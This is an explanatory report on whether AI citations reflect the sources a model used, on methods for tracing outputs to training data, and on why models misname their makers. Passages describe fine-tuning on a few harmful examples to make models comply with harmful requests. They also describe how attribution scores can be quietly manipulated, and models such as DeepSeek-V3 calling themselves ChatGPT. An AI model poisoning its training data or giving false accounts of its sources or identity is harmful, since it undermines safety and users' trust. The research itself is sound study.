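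Whether this misled lawyers depends on what they expected from the tool. The FTC judges an advertisement aimed at a particular group from that group's point of view, and lawyers know that they must read a case before citing it. But they pay for such a tool partly so that they can read less, and a lawyer could reasonably expect a "hallucination-free" citation to support the sentence it follows. The advertisement would have been accurate if it had said that every linked case is real and that lawyers should check whether it supports the answer.

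The percentages are now old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study seems to have used earlier versions of the products. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products, published newer results on legal research in October 2025, but they cover ChatGPT and three smaller legal tools, not Lexis or Westlaw.

### Testing whether the model used the source

All the measurements so far concern support or accuracy. To measure faithfulness, researchers have to change what the model reads and see how that affects its citations.

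Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, a RAG model from Cohere, the company that the publishers are suing over invented articles. They used Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. The test had four steps:

1. The model answered the question with citations.
2. The researchers took a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to a passage that the model hadn't cited for that phrase.
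3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers counted how often it now cited the altered passage.

A model that cites the passages it used shouldn't cite one just because it contains a couple of stray words. When the researchers planted the phrase in a random document, Command R+ cited that document 12 per cent of the time. The figure was 57 per cent for a relevant passage that the first answer hadn't cited, and 55 per cent for a passage that it had cited for some other point.

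The abstract summarises this as unfaithfulness in "up to 57%" of citations. That figure comes from one version of the test, after the passages had been tampered with. It doesn't mean that 57 per cent of citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

The test also lacked a control, as Khan and Bhuyan (2026) point out in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. If a model already cites a passage for one point, it may well cite it again for that point, with or without the planted words. They repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and compared each altered run with one that had no planted words. When they counted any citation of a passage that the model was already citing, the rates were 79 to 90 per cent with the planted words and 100 per cent without them. The high rate resulted from how the researchers had chosen the passages. This casts some doubt on the 55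 per cent for Command R+, but the 57 per cent doesn't have the same problem, because the model hadn't cited those passages before.

With the control in place, the planted words attracted the citation 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of the time on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

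Several differences between the studies may explain why these rates are much lower than 57 per cent. They used different models. Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the wrong source only by dropping the right one, whereas Command R+ could cite both. Wallat and colleagues also counted only answers in which the original phrase reappeared.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another way to read their results. They had told the model to answer from the passages, and the altered passage contained the planted words, so the model may have been following instructions when it cited that passage. This reading is less convincing in the Ledger example. "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't identify his character, so a citation to the cartoon would fail an ordinary test of support.

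A more serious doubt seems to be that writing a sentence and choosing its citation are separate steps, even if one model does both. Qwen may have read the article about Ledger, taken the answer from it and then picked the wrong number by matching words. The experiment shows that the citation is poor evidence of what the model used, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the source. A citation that stays in place doesn't prove that the model relied on the source either, since a model answering from memory could match the right passage every time.

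Training a model to find correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The experiment could have missed an improvement of a few percentage points, though probably not one of seven or more. The result makes sense because the reward didn't depend on which passage the agent cited.

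There is also indirect evidence about whether Google's overviews use their sources. Agnoli and colleagues graded the overviews against the doctors' criteria and found no relationship between how well the sources supported an overview and how accurate and complete it was. Overviews with no citations scored 40.4 per cent, and those with citations 39.2 per cent. Gemini may have answered largely from its weights, or written first and looked for sources later. Or it may have used the pages, but they were no better a source than its weights. Researchers would need to compare Gemini's answers with and without retrieval to separate these explanations, which outsiders can't do for the overviews.

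The company behind the Lee app could run such a test because it controls the documents. It could make a private copy of her papers, change 200 pieces of advice in plausible ways, such as "two days" to "four days", and ask the app about each one. If the answers matched the altered papers 180 times, the company would have good evidence that the app relies on them. If they matched only 30 times, most of the answers would be coming from elsewhere, even if the original papers supported every cited answer.

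### What readers do with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed participants answers from a commercial chatbot with no citations, one or five. The citations were either relevant to the answer or random. Participants reported more trust in answers with citations, even random ones.

Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. When the citations were random, checking probably exposed the bad ones. But participants chose whether to check, and people who already distrust an answer are more likely to look at its sources, so the effect of opening citations is less well established than the effect of adding them.

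People also seem to prefer answers with more citations. On Search Arena, a public website, users compare answers from two AI search systems and vote for the better one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (*Search Arena*, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes and found that the number of citations influenced users' choices even when the cited pages didn't directly support the text. Heavily cited answers may differ in other ways that users like, so the votes alone are weaker evidence than an experiment. But together with the results on random citations, they suggest that the links themselves are persuasive.

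This gives developers a bad incentive, because training or selecting models by users' votes will tend to produce more citations, whether or not they are good. In the invented answer about ankles, attaching all five sources to every sentence would have cut precision from 60 to 20 per cent, but might have won more votes.

Google puts a notice under its AI answers that they "may include mistakes". Like the medical disclaimer on the Lee app, the notice doesn't address the key belief, in this case that the linked website supports the sentence. Such mistakes may also harm the source. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42 per cent of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

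Few readers open the sources. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), and people may overstate how often they check. The rate was lower when Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed them an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it in 1 per cent of visits.

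At that rate, an overview that 10,000 people see will get about 100 clicks on its sources. If those clicks are spread evenly over eight links, each link will get 12 or 13. If one of the links doesn't support its sentence, more than 9,980 people will have seen the citation without opening the page.

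## Tracing an output to training data: what the methods can and cannot show

When a model answers from its weights, there is no cited page to open, so anyone who wants to know where the answer came from has to work backwards to the training data. Suppose the Lee app, with no retrieval, tells a patient, "You can usually start walking on a mild sprain within two days." The company wants to say that this advice comes from Dr Lee's papers, which were in the training data. Researchers can investigate this claim by estimating how the answer would have differed without the papers, or by searching the training data for documents that resemble the answer.

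### Removing a document and retraining

The causal influence of a document on an output is how much the output would change if the developer retrained the model without that document. Since a language model produces probabilities, researchers usually measure the change in the probability of the answer. If the model gives "two days" a probability of 0.60, and a model trained without Lee's paper gives it 0.45, the paper's influence is 0.15.

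One retrained model isn't enough, because training involves chance. The training program shuffles the data and usually starts from random weights, so two models trained on the same documents will differ. If repeated training on the full data gave probabilities anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70, a single result of 0.45 would show nothing about Lee's paper. The company would have to train several models with the paper and several without it, and compare the averages.

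A company that fine-tuned a model on Lee's books could do this for each book, but nobody can do it for every document in the pretraining data, because there are billions of documents and each would need its own retrained models.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function uses only the trained model to estimate the effect of removing a training example. It calculates how the model would change if that example counted very slightly more or less, then scales that change proportionally to full removal. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s for much simpler models.

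Let θ stand for the model's weights, L(z, θ) for its error on a training example z, and R(θ) for its average error over all N examples. Training looks for the weights that make R as small as possible. Now give one example a small extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimise R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Each example already counts for 1/N of the average, so setting ε to −1/N removes z completely. At a minimum the slope is zero:

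∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Here ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, and then setting ε to zero, gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

H is the Hessian, or curvature matrix, which records how each slope of the average error changes as each weight changes. Multiplying by −1/N gives the estimated shift in the weights when the developer removes z. If f is some feature of the output, such as the probability of "two days", multiplying that shift by the gradient of f gives the estimated change in the output:

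change in f from removing z ≈ (1/N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The estimate is large when the training example has a large gradient, the loss has little curvature in the direction of that gradient, and the output is sensitive to the resulting change in the weights.

The mean of three numbers is a small enough model to check by hand. Take 2, 4 and 12, let θ be a single weight, and let the error on a number z be ½(z − θ)². The average error is smallest when θ is the mean, 6. The slope of the error on 12 is θ − z, or −6. The curvature is 1, and because the output is θ itself, its gradient is also 1. The estimated effect of removing 12 is therefore

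(1/3) × 1 × (1/1) × (−6) = −2

The formula predicts that the mean will fall by 2, from 6 to 4, but the mean of 2 and 4 is 3, so it falls by 3. The estimate is too small because it is based on a constant rate of fall, but the mean actually falls faster as the weight on 12 shrinks and the other numbers make up more of the total weight.

For a mean of N numbers, the estimate is (N − 1)/N of the true change, so it is a third too small for three numbers but only 0.1 per cent too small for a thousand. The method would therefore be more accurate for larger training sets if language models behaved like means.

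### Two documents that teach the same fact

Even a perfect measurement of causal influence can give a strange result when documents repeat each other. Suppose two training documents state the same fact, and a model trained on both answers a question about it correctly 90 per cent of the time. Removing either document from the training data leaves the figure at 90 per cent, but removing both lowers it to 10 per cent.

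Removing either document alone changes nothing, so each has zero causal influence, but removing both causes a drop of 80 percentage points. Testing one document at a time attributes none of that drop to either document.

The influence function has the same weakness. Once a model gives the right answer a probability near 1, its error on both documents and the slopes are close to zero, so both estimates are too.

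A result of zero correctly indicates that the output would have been the same without the document, but it is a poor measure of who deserves credit. Thousands of websites probably recommend walking early on a mild sprain. Removing Lee's paper might therefore leave the app's advice unchanged, even if she was the first doctor to recommend it and all the websites took it from her. Similarly, many other scholars have explained Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, so Claude might have described it to Geddes just as well if her own papers had been missing from the training data.

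Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve part of this problem. They average what a document adds over every possible order of adding the documents. In the example, each document adds 80 points when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 40. But the calculation needs a model for every combination of documents, which means more than a million models for 20 documents. It also doesn't separate originals from copies, so a website that copied Lee's paper would get the same 40 points as Lee.

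### Why the estimate weakens in large networks

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it has 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Researchers use approximations. One of the best, EK-FAC, handles each layer separately and ignores how weights in different layers interact, which causes errors that more data can't remove.

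The derivation also assumes that the error is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. The error of a large network has many separate valleys (it is "non-convex"), and a retrained model may end up in a different one, which a formula based on one set of weights can't predict. Developers often stop training before the model reaches the bottom of any valley. A valley floor can be flat in some directions, so that the weights can move without changing the error. The curvature in those directions is zero, and inverting the matrix would mean dividing by zero.

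The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes its result. With damping of 1, the curvature in the three-number example becomes 2, and the estimated fall in the mean shrinks from 2 to 1, although the true fall is 3.

The calculation is also slow. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring 100,000 documents for a single prompt took about an hour on 16 graphics processors, for a model with only about a billion weights. At that rate, scoring a billion documents would take more than a year.

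Some training doesn't fit the formula because the model helps to produce its own data. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives scores for them and learns from those scores. A document that changed the model's early answers would also have changed its later training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) proves that the effect of one item can't in general be recovered from records of such training, though it identifies a class of cases in which this is possible.

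### How influence estimates do in tests

An early study, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), found that these problems were serious in practice. The researchers fine-tuned two open models on 20 harmful examples mixed with harmless ones. The harmful examples were enough to make the models comply with about 90 per cent of harmful requests. The researchers then used each method to try to identify which training examples had led to a harmful answer.

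When half the examples were harmful, the influence methods picked out a harmful one at least 82 per cent of the time. When only 8 per cent were harmful, they did so 0.1 to 21 per cent of the time, depending on the model and method. One method traced an answer about insider trading to a text about recycling paper. A simpler technique, which compares the model's internal states as it processes two texts, was right at least 96 per cent of the time.

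The test is weaker evidence against these methods than it seems, because the harmful examples partly duplicate one another. Removing one of the 20 might have changed little while the other 19 remained, so a low score for each could be correct. The simpler technique may have succeeded because harmful texts resemble each other. But duplication doesn't explain why a method would attribute the output to the text about recycling.

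Li and colleagues also argue that in fine-tuned language models damping can outweigh the real curvature. The formula then does little more than compare the training example's gradient with the output's. This would explain why, in their tests, methods that estimated the curvature did about as well as methods that ignored it.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, compared them on choosing training data, finding toxic examples and tracing facts to the documents that support them. No method was best at everything, and alternatives that needed less computing were often as good. In one test of choosing pretraining data, a classifier that rates how educational a text is did slightly better than comparing gradients, which needed about ten times as much computing.

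Tracing facts is the task closest to checking a source claim. In earlier tests, a plain word search often did best because the answer and its source contained the same names. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by replacing names in the source documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The word search then put between 24 and 31 per cent of the relevant documents in its top 50, and gradient comparison between 49 and 63 per cent. On the largest model, with 8 billion weights, comparing internal states did as well as gradient comparison. EK-FAC was too demanding to run on that model. The researchers also retrained models without the documents that attribution methods had identified, which gives better evidence of cause than a ranking. Removing those documents changed the models' factual answers more than removing documents chosen in other ways.

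In the toxicity tests, the attribution methods often mistook polite refusals of toxic requests for toxic examples when the researchers added these refusals to the harmless data. Refusals and toxic examples discuss the same subjects but teach opposite behaviour. A method with this weakness might trace the app's advice to a paper in which Lee argues against walking early.

Newer work tries to avoid the curvature matrix altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many slightly altered versions of the trained model, favouring versions with low error. For each version they record the error on a training example and the output of interest, and then calculate

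influence = −covariance(error on the training example, output)

If the output of interest is the model's error on a question, that error and the error on the training example will rise and fall together when the example helps the model answer the question. For the numbers 2, 4 and 12, with the mean as the output, the basic formula again gives 2.

To test the method, Kreer and colleagues retrained a small image model on many random subsets of its data and compared the predicted changes with the real ones. The method did about as well as EK-FAC on this model, but worse on a language model with 14 million weights. It was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest language models they tried, but they didn't compare accuracy there because retraining those models would have taken too much compute.

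### Deleting influential examples and rewriting them

If influence scores worked as intended, deleting the highest-scoring examples should change a model's behaviour more than deleting random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, using four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. They then deleted the 2.5 per cent of examples at each end of the ranking, doubled their weight in training or rewrote their answers, retraining the model each time.

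Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers had strong effects in the intended direction, larger than those of rewriting random examples. The researchers found much the same when they repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests. The table shows one model's scores on HarmBench, a set of such requests, where a higher score means a safer model. Without any changes, the model scored 0.841.

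| What the researchers did | To the examples ranked most helpful to refusal | To random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted them | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Doubled their weight | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewrote the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |
| Rewrote the answers to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |

Deleting the "most helpful" examples did slightly less harm than deleting random ones, and doubling their weight made the model slightly less safe. These differences are small and may be due to chance, but they don't support a claim that the model refuses harmful requests because of those examples. The rewriting results show that the ranking still identified places where changing the text would change the model.

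Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, also found that deletion often did little. When they filtered out fine-tuning examples that showed habits such as bold formatting or telling users that their feelings are valid, the habits survived in most cases. A commenter on the post reports a quick attempt to repeat the work, in which removing the bold type from the right examples did help. The commenter changed the examples instead of deleting them, so the result may fit with what Luo and colleagues found.

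These are all broad habits that a model can learn from many examples, so duplication probably explains part of the failure. A rare fact stated in one document might be easier to remove.

If the company behind the Lee app fine-tuned the model on her books, it could adapt the earlier altered-papers test by fine-tuning a second copy on the altered books. If the second model recommends four days, the first very likely learned its advice from the books. If the second still recommends two, the advice probably comes from pretraining.

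### Searching the training data for the same words

Matching methods compare the answer with the training documents and don't try to estimate cause. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes both its OLMo models and their training data, offers a matching tool to anyone who uses them. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds. The tool works in five steps:

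1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. A stretch can't run past the end of a sentence or cut a word in half, and the tool ignores it if it lies inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance. To estimate this, it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a stretch, which favours long stretches with rare words. It keeps about one for every 20 tokens in the answer.
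3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It merges stretches that overlap, and excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. The user sees the matching words highlighted in the answer and can open the documents.

The search is fast because the institute has built an index that sorts every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary.

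In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found those words in the training data. A user could open a matching document, follow its web address and judge whether the site is reliable. In another example, the tool matched a phrase in a Tolkien-style story to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, which is more than an outsider can learn about most commercial models from the summaries the law now requires. But Liu and colleagues warn that the matching documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, nor as evidence or citations for it. The model could have learned the claim about the Space Needle from hundreds of other pages that word it differently. The matching words might also come from a page where the writer goes on to deny the claim.

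The documents aren't always relevant either. On a scale from 0 to 3, another AI model rated the top-ranked document 1.82 on average and the top five 1.50. People gave similar scores when rating an earlier version of the tool.

The search also misses sources that the model has paraphrased. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with the variables renamed, which doesn't change what the code does. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke up the match. If the app tells patients to "begin putting weight on the foot after 48 hours", a search for exact words may not find Lee's advice to start walking within two days, even if the model learned it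 from her.

### Finding the source of an invented fact

To test a method that can cope with paraphrase, researchers need to know the true source of each answer. They usually can't know this for real facts, which appear in too many places. In *DataDignity*, a Microsoft study, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) solved this problem by inventing the facts. They had language models write encyclopaedia articles about people, places and events that don't exist, and kept 3,537. They then trained nine open models further on the articles and on altered versions of them, and asked five questions about each article. A tracing method had to rank the documents by how likely they were to support the model's answer.

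Some of the altered versions were paraphrases, which counted as correct sources. Others were decoys that kept an article's subject, style and much of its wording but changed or left out the facts needed to answer the questions. A method that measured only text similarity would rank the decoys highly.

The researchers compared eleven text-search methods with two of their own. SteerFuse adds information from the target model's internal states to a text search. They trained ScoringModel, a separate ranking model, on answers to questions about 80 per cent of the articles and tested it on the rest. The table shows how often a true source appeared among the top ten documents.

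| How the researchers asked the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| As part of a role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| With many words swapped for unrelated ones | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 42.3% | 52.2% |

ScoringModel was clearly the best, but it missed the true source nearly half the time on average, and more than four times in five for indirect questions. Patients often ask indirectly, for example by describing a fall and asking whether they can go to work on Thursday.

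Tracing outputs to real training data would be harder still. The test involved ranking thousands of documents instead of billions, and each fact came from a single article and its variants. ScoringModel was also trained on answers whose true sources the researchers already knew. A company tracing ordinary pretraining data doesn't have such answers.

The invented facts also obscure the difference between a document that supports an answer and one that caused it. A model could hardly have known about a nonexistent town without training on the article about it, so a document that supports the answer very likely caused it too. That inference fails for advice on sprains, which the model could have learned elsewhere. Li and colleagues say that a high rank is "not a definitive causal claim" and recommend the method as an aid for human reviewers.

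### How far influence and similarity agree

If similar documents were usually the influential ones, a text search could replace the influence calculation and use less compute. Anders and colleagues tested this on six language models with up to 1.7 billion weights. For each of 100 prompts, they ranked 100,000 documents by EK-FAC influence and again by BM25 similarity to the prompt and response.

On OLMo2-1B, the two methods' top 100 documents had 11 per cent in common. That is far more than the roughly 0.1 per cent expected from unrelated rankings, but most of the documents still differed. For a question about opening locked doors, a document about Scrum, a way of managing software projects, ranked third in the text search and 9,772nd under the influence method.

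The agreement also depended on the direction of comparison. Of the 100 most similar documents, 34 per cent were among the 1,000 most influential, but only 28 per cent of the 100 most influential were among the 1,000 most similar. Anders and colleagues suggest using text search to find candidates and then ranking those by influence. This would save much computing, but it would miss any influential documents that the search did not find. Judging by these figures, there would probably be many.

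The study can't show which ranking is closer to the truth, because the researchers didn't retrain any model without the documents. When they used a cruder influence estimate that ignores curvature, agreement with text search fell from 11 per cent to 1 per cent. So two methods for measuring influence can produce very different lists for the same answer. A company that said "our attribution tool traced this advice to Dr Lee" would have to specify the tool, because a different one might have led to somebody else.

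### Manipulating the scores

People have more reason to manipulate attribution scores when money depends on them. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how organisations might use the scores. A group of hospitals could divide payments according to how much each one's data improved a shared model, and a marketplace could drop suppliers whose scores are too low.

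Gao and colleagues studied federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. They found that one participant could substantially raise its own measured contribution, and lower most honest participants' shares, by adding a little synthetic data to its training. The finished model was about as accurate as before, and standard checks for suspicious behaviour didn't catch the change.

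The party that trains the model can cheat too. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, showed that small changes to a model can push the influence scores of chosen examples in a desired direction. An earlier version of the paper, *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024), explains that this is hard to catch because an auditor could detect a company that published false scores, but would need access to the training process to notice one that calculated its scores correctly from a model it had quietly adjusted. The paper also proves that some examples have scores that no change to the model can alter.

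Neither study attacked a large language model. Yadav and colleagues used simple classifiers, and the scores in the federated study measure contributions to a shared model rather than to a single answer. But both studies undermine the assumption that if a model works normally, its scores must be trustworthy.

When publishers share a fixed sum in proportion to their scores, one publisher's higher score reduces what the others receive. Suppose five publishers share $100,000 and each has a score of 20, so each gets $20,000. If one raises its score to 30, it receives 30/110 of the money, or about $27,300, and the other four get about $18,200 each. Users see no difference in the product, so they have no reason to complain.

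Duplicates would distort payments even if nobody altered the model. If payment depended on the effect of removing one document at a time, a rival could cut Lee's payment to nothing by republishing her findings in its own words. If payment were based on Shapley values instead, the rival would collect half of what she had earned before.

Because of these weaknesses, scores are a poor basis for automatic payments, though they could still help reviewers decide which documents to examine. A licence fee for using Lee's books in training depends only on whether the company used them, which it can record and an auditor can check. For retrieval, the company could pay each time the system fetches one of her papers. Fetches are easier to count than influence is to measure, though fetching a paper doesn't prove that the model used it. People could inflate the count by asking questions that prompt the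 system to fetch her papers, so the scheme would need some protection against that.

When a score is used to credit a source publicly, readers may mistake it for a measurement. The number in "Dr Lee contributed 12 per cent of this answer" could change with the approximation, the damping or the documents included in the search, even though the statement sounds factual.

### What each method can justify about one answer

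The company behind the Lee app couldn't run most of these tests if it rents its model. Searching requires the training data, influence functions also require the weights, and retraining requires both and a large budget. If the company had all of these and every test favoured Lee's paper, the following are the strongest sentences it could justify about the advice to start walking within two days.

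| Method | Strongest sentence |
|---|---|
| Repeated retraining with and without the paper | "Without this paper in its training data, the model would on average have given 'two days' a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.60." |
| Influence function | "By one estimate, giving this paper slightly more weight in training would have raised the probability of this answer more than doing so for any other document we checked." |
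| Search for exact words | "These eight words of the answer also appear in this paper, which was in the training data." |
| Ranking by shared words | "Of the training documents we searched, this one has the most distinctive vocabulary in common with the answer." |
| Trained ranking model | "Our ranking model lists this paper among the ten documents most likely to support the answer. In tests on invented facts, such lists included a true source about half the time." |

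The sentence the company wanted to use, "This advice comes from Dr Lee's papers", is a stronger claim than any of these. Even in the retraining result, "two days" still had a probability of 0.45 in a model trained without the paper.

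## What models say about their own training and identity

A patient who wants to know where the Lee app's advice comes from could ask the app, "Were you trained on Dr Lee's papers?" The app will almost certainly answer, but the model predicts that answer the same way it predicts its advice on ankles. It has no list of its training documents to consult unless the company gives it documentation to look up.

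### Where the answer comes from

The easiest way for a developer to set a model's answers about its training is through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. If a system prompt that gives the model a persona includes the sentence "You were trained on Dr Lee's papers", the model will probably repeat this to patients whether or not it is true.

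Developers can also fine-tune a model on questions and answers about itself. *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists "self-cognition" among the subjects of its fine-tuning data. Developers can make such answers very consistent. Users had caught Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, naming OpenAI as its developer. When Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) later tested it for *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Spark answered every question about its identity with the same introduction as "iFLYTEK Spark". This answer was correct, presumably because iFlytek had supplied it, but Spark would probably have repeated a false answer from iFlytek just as reliably.

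Without either of these, the model answers as its pretraining text suggests an AI assistant would. Much of that text is about ChatGPT, and some of it is copied conversations in which the assistant calls itself ChatGPT. According to a comment on the forum post *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, some models trained on text from before 2022 claimed to be Siri or Alexa.

How often a model identifies itself can vary widely by language. ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, which compares ten languages, shows that hy3-preview did so 98.2 per cent of the time in simplified Chinese and 0.9 per cent in French. GPT-5.5 ranged from 66 per cent in English to 100 per cent in Korean. If the models were looking up their identity in training records, the results would be the same in every language.

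The origin of a wrong answer could matter under the FTC's distinction between design decisions and hallucinations. Putting a false sentence in the system prompt is a design decision by the company. If the model picked up a wrong name from the web, the company could more plausibly call the answer a hallucination, at least until users reported it.

### DeepSeek-V3 calls itself ChatGPT

DeepSeek released its model V3 in December 2024, and within days users were posting answers in which it called itself ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* (2024) reports the same result from its own tests. The model described itself as a version of GPT-4 from 2023, gave instructions for OpenAI's API when asked about DeepSeek's, and told some of GPT-4's jokes with the same punchlines. Its answers about its name varied between attempts. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem* quotes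 the researcher Lucas Beyer, who got "ChatGPT" in five out of eight attempts and "DeepSeekV3" in the other three.

One explanation is that the web pages DeepSeek collected happened to include ChatGPT's answers. The other is distillation, in which a developer deliberately trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using distillation to build competing models.

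Mike Cook of King's College London told TechCrunch that V3 had obviously seen raw ChatGPT responses, but that it wasn't clear where and it could have been an accident. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, however, told the site that a model trained on such text by accident would not necessarily reproduce OpenAI's customised messages, so partial distillation would not be surprising.

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of its paper, DeepSeek later wrote that it had trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", but DeepSeek said it had not intentionally included synthetic data from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining. It also told *Nature*'s referees that R1, its later reasoning model, had not learned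 by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025).

One of these denials covers only the pretraining of V3-Base, and the other covers only R1's reasoning examples. The chatbot that people questioned in December was V3-Base after fine-tuning, and another chatbot's name could plausibly have entered through the fine-tuning examples.

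The answer "I am ChatGPT" helps to decide between the explanations only if it is much more likely under one of them:

odds of distillation after the answer = odds before × (chance of the answer with distillation ÷ chance without it)

Suppose a model is equally likely to have been distilled from ChatGPT or trained only on web text, and that 60 per cent of distilled models would call themselves ChatGPT, compared with 40 per cent of the others. If the model calls itself ChatGPT, the probability that it was distilled rises from 50 to only 60 per cent. These figures are invented, but the real rate among models trained only on web text can't be tiny, because many models misidentify themselves. A model that names itself correctly could still have been distilled, because a developer that deliberately copied ChatGPT's replies could replace the name before training.

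TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* called DeepSeek's claim to be ChatGPT "all the proof I need" in its headline. The same reasoning would imply that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a copy of two rivals, because *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports that, when questioned in Chinese, the model gave its name as ChatGPT in one reply and named DeepSeek as its developer in another.

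Account records are better evidence than self-descriptions. According to the same post, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which develops the Kimi models) of distilling Claude through about 24,000 accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Such records can show that a company collected Claude's outputs, but not what it did with them.

### How often models name the wrong maker

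Li, Zhuang and colleagues call this kind of mistake identity confusion. They compiled 77 questions about identity and tested 27 models with them. They questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and vice versa, and stopped testing each model after its first mistake. Seven of the 27 models showed confusion. In 63.13 per cent of the cases, the model was wrong about who had created it. The models rarely got their own names wrong, possibly because developers had already corrected that well-publicised error.

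To find the cause of the confusion, Li and colleagues compared the outputs of models that gave another model's name with the outputs of the models named, measuring how often each part of speech, such as nouns and verbs, appeared. The outputs differed considerably, and the researchers concluded that the confusion came from hallucination, not copying.

This is reasonable evidence that the company didn't just put its own label on somebody else's model, but it doesn't rule out training on another model's answers. A model could learn to call itself ChatGPT from a few thousand ChatGPT replies and still use nouns and verbs in different proportions than ChatGPT does.

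The researchers also asked 208 users which tasks they would still give a model after various errors. The total number of tasks fell by 13.7 per cent after a wrong answer that 3.11 is greater than 3.8, by 28.3 per cent after inconsistent answers to the same question, and by 34.5 to 40.6 per cent after identity confusion, depending on which of six kinds it was. Nearly 30 per cent of the users thought the most likely cause of identity confusion was plagiarism of another model. A wrong answer about a model's identity can therefore damage its developer's reputation even if the developer copied nothing.

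More recent tests show that the problem has persisted. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports the results of sending 56 queries to each of 102 models without a system prompt. Either 38 or 36 of the models named another model at least once (the post gives both figures). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77 per cent of its answers, and Kimi K2.5, which often called itself Claude, in 39 per cent. Finished products probably make fewer such mistakes, because their system prompts usually include the product's name.

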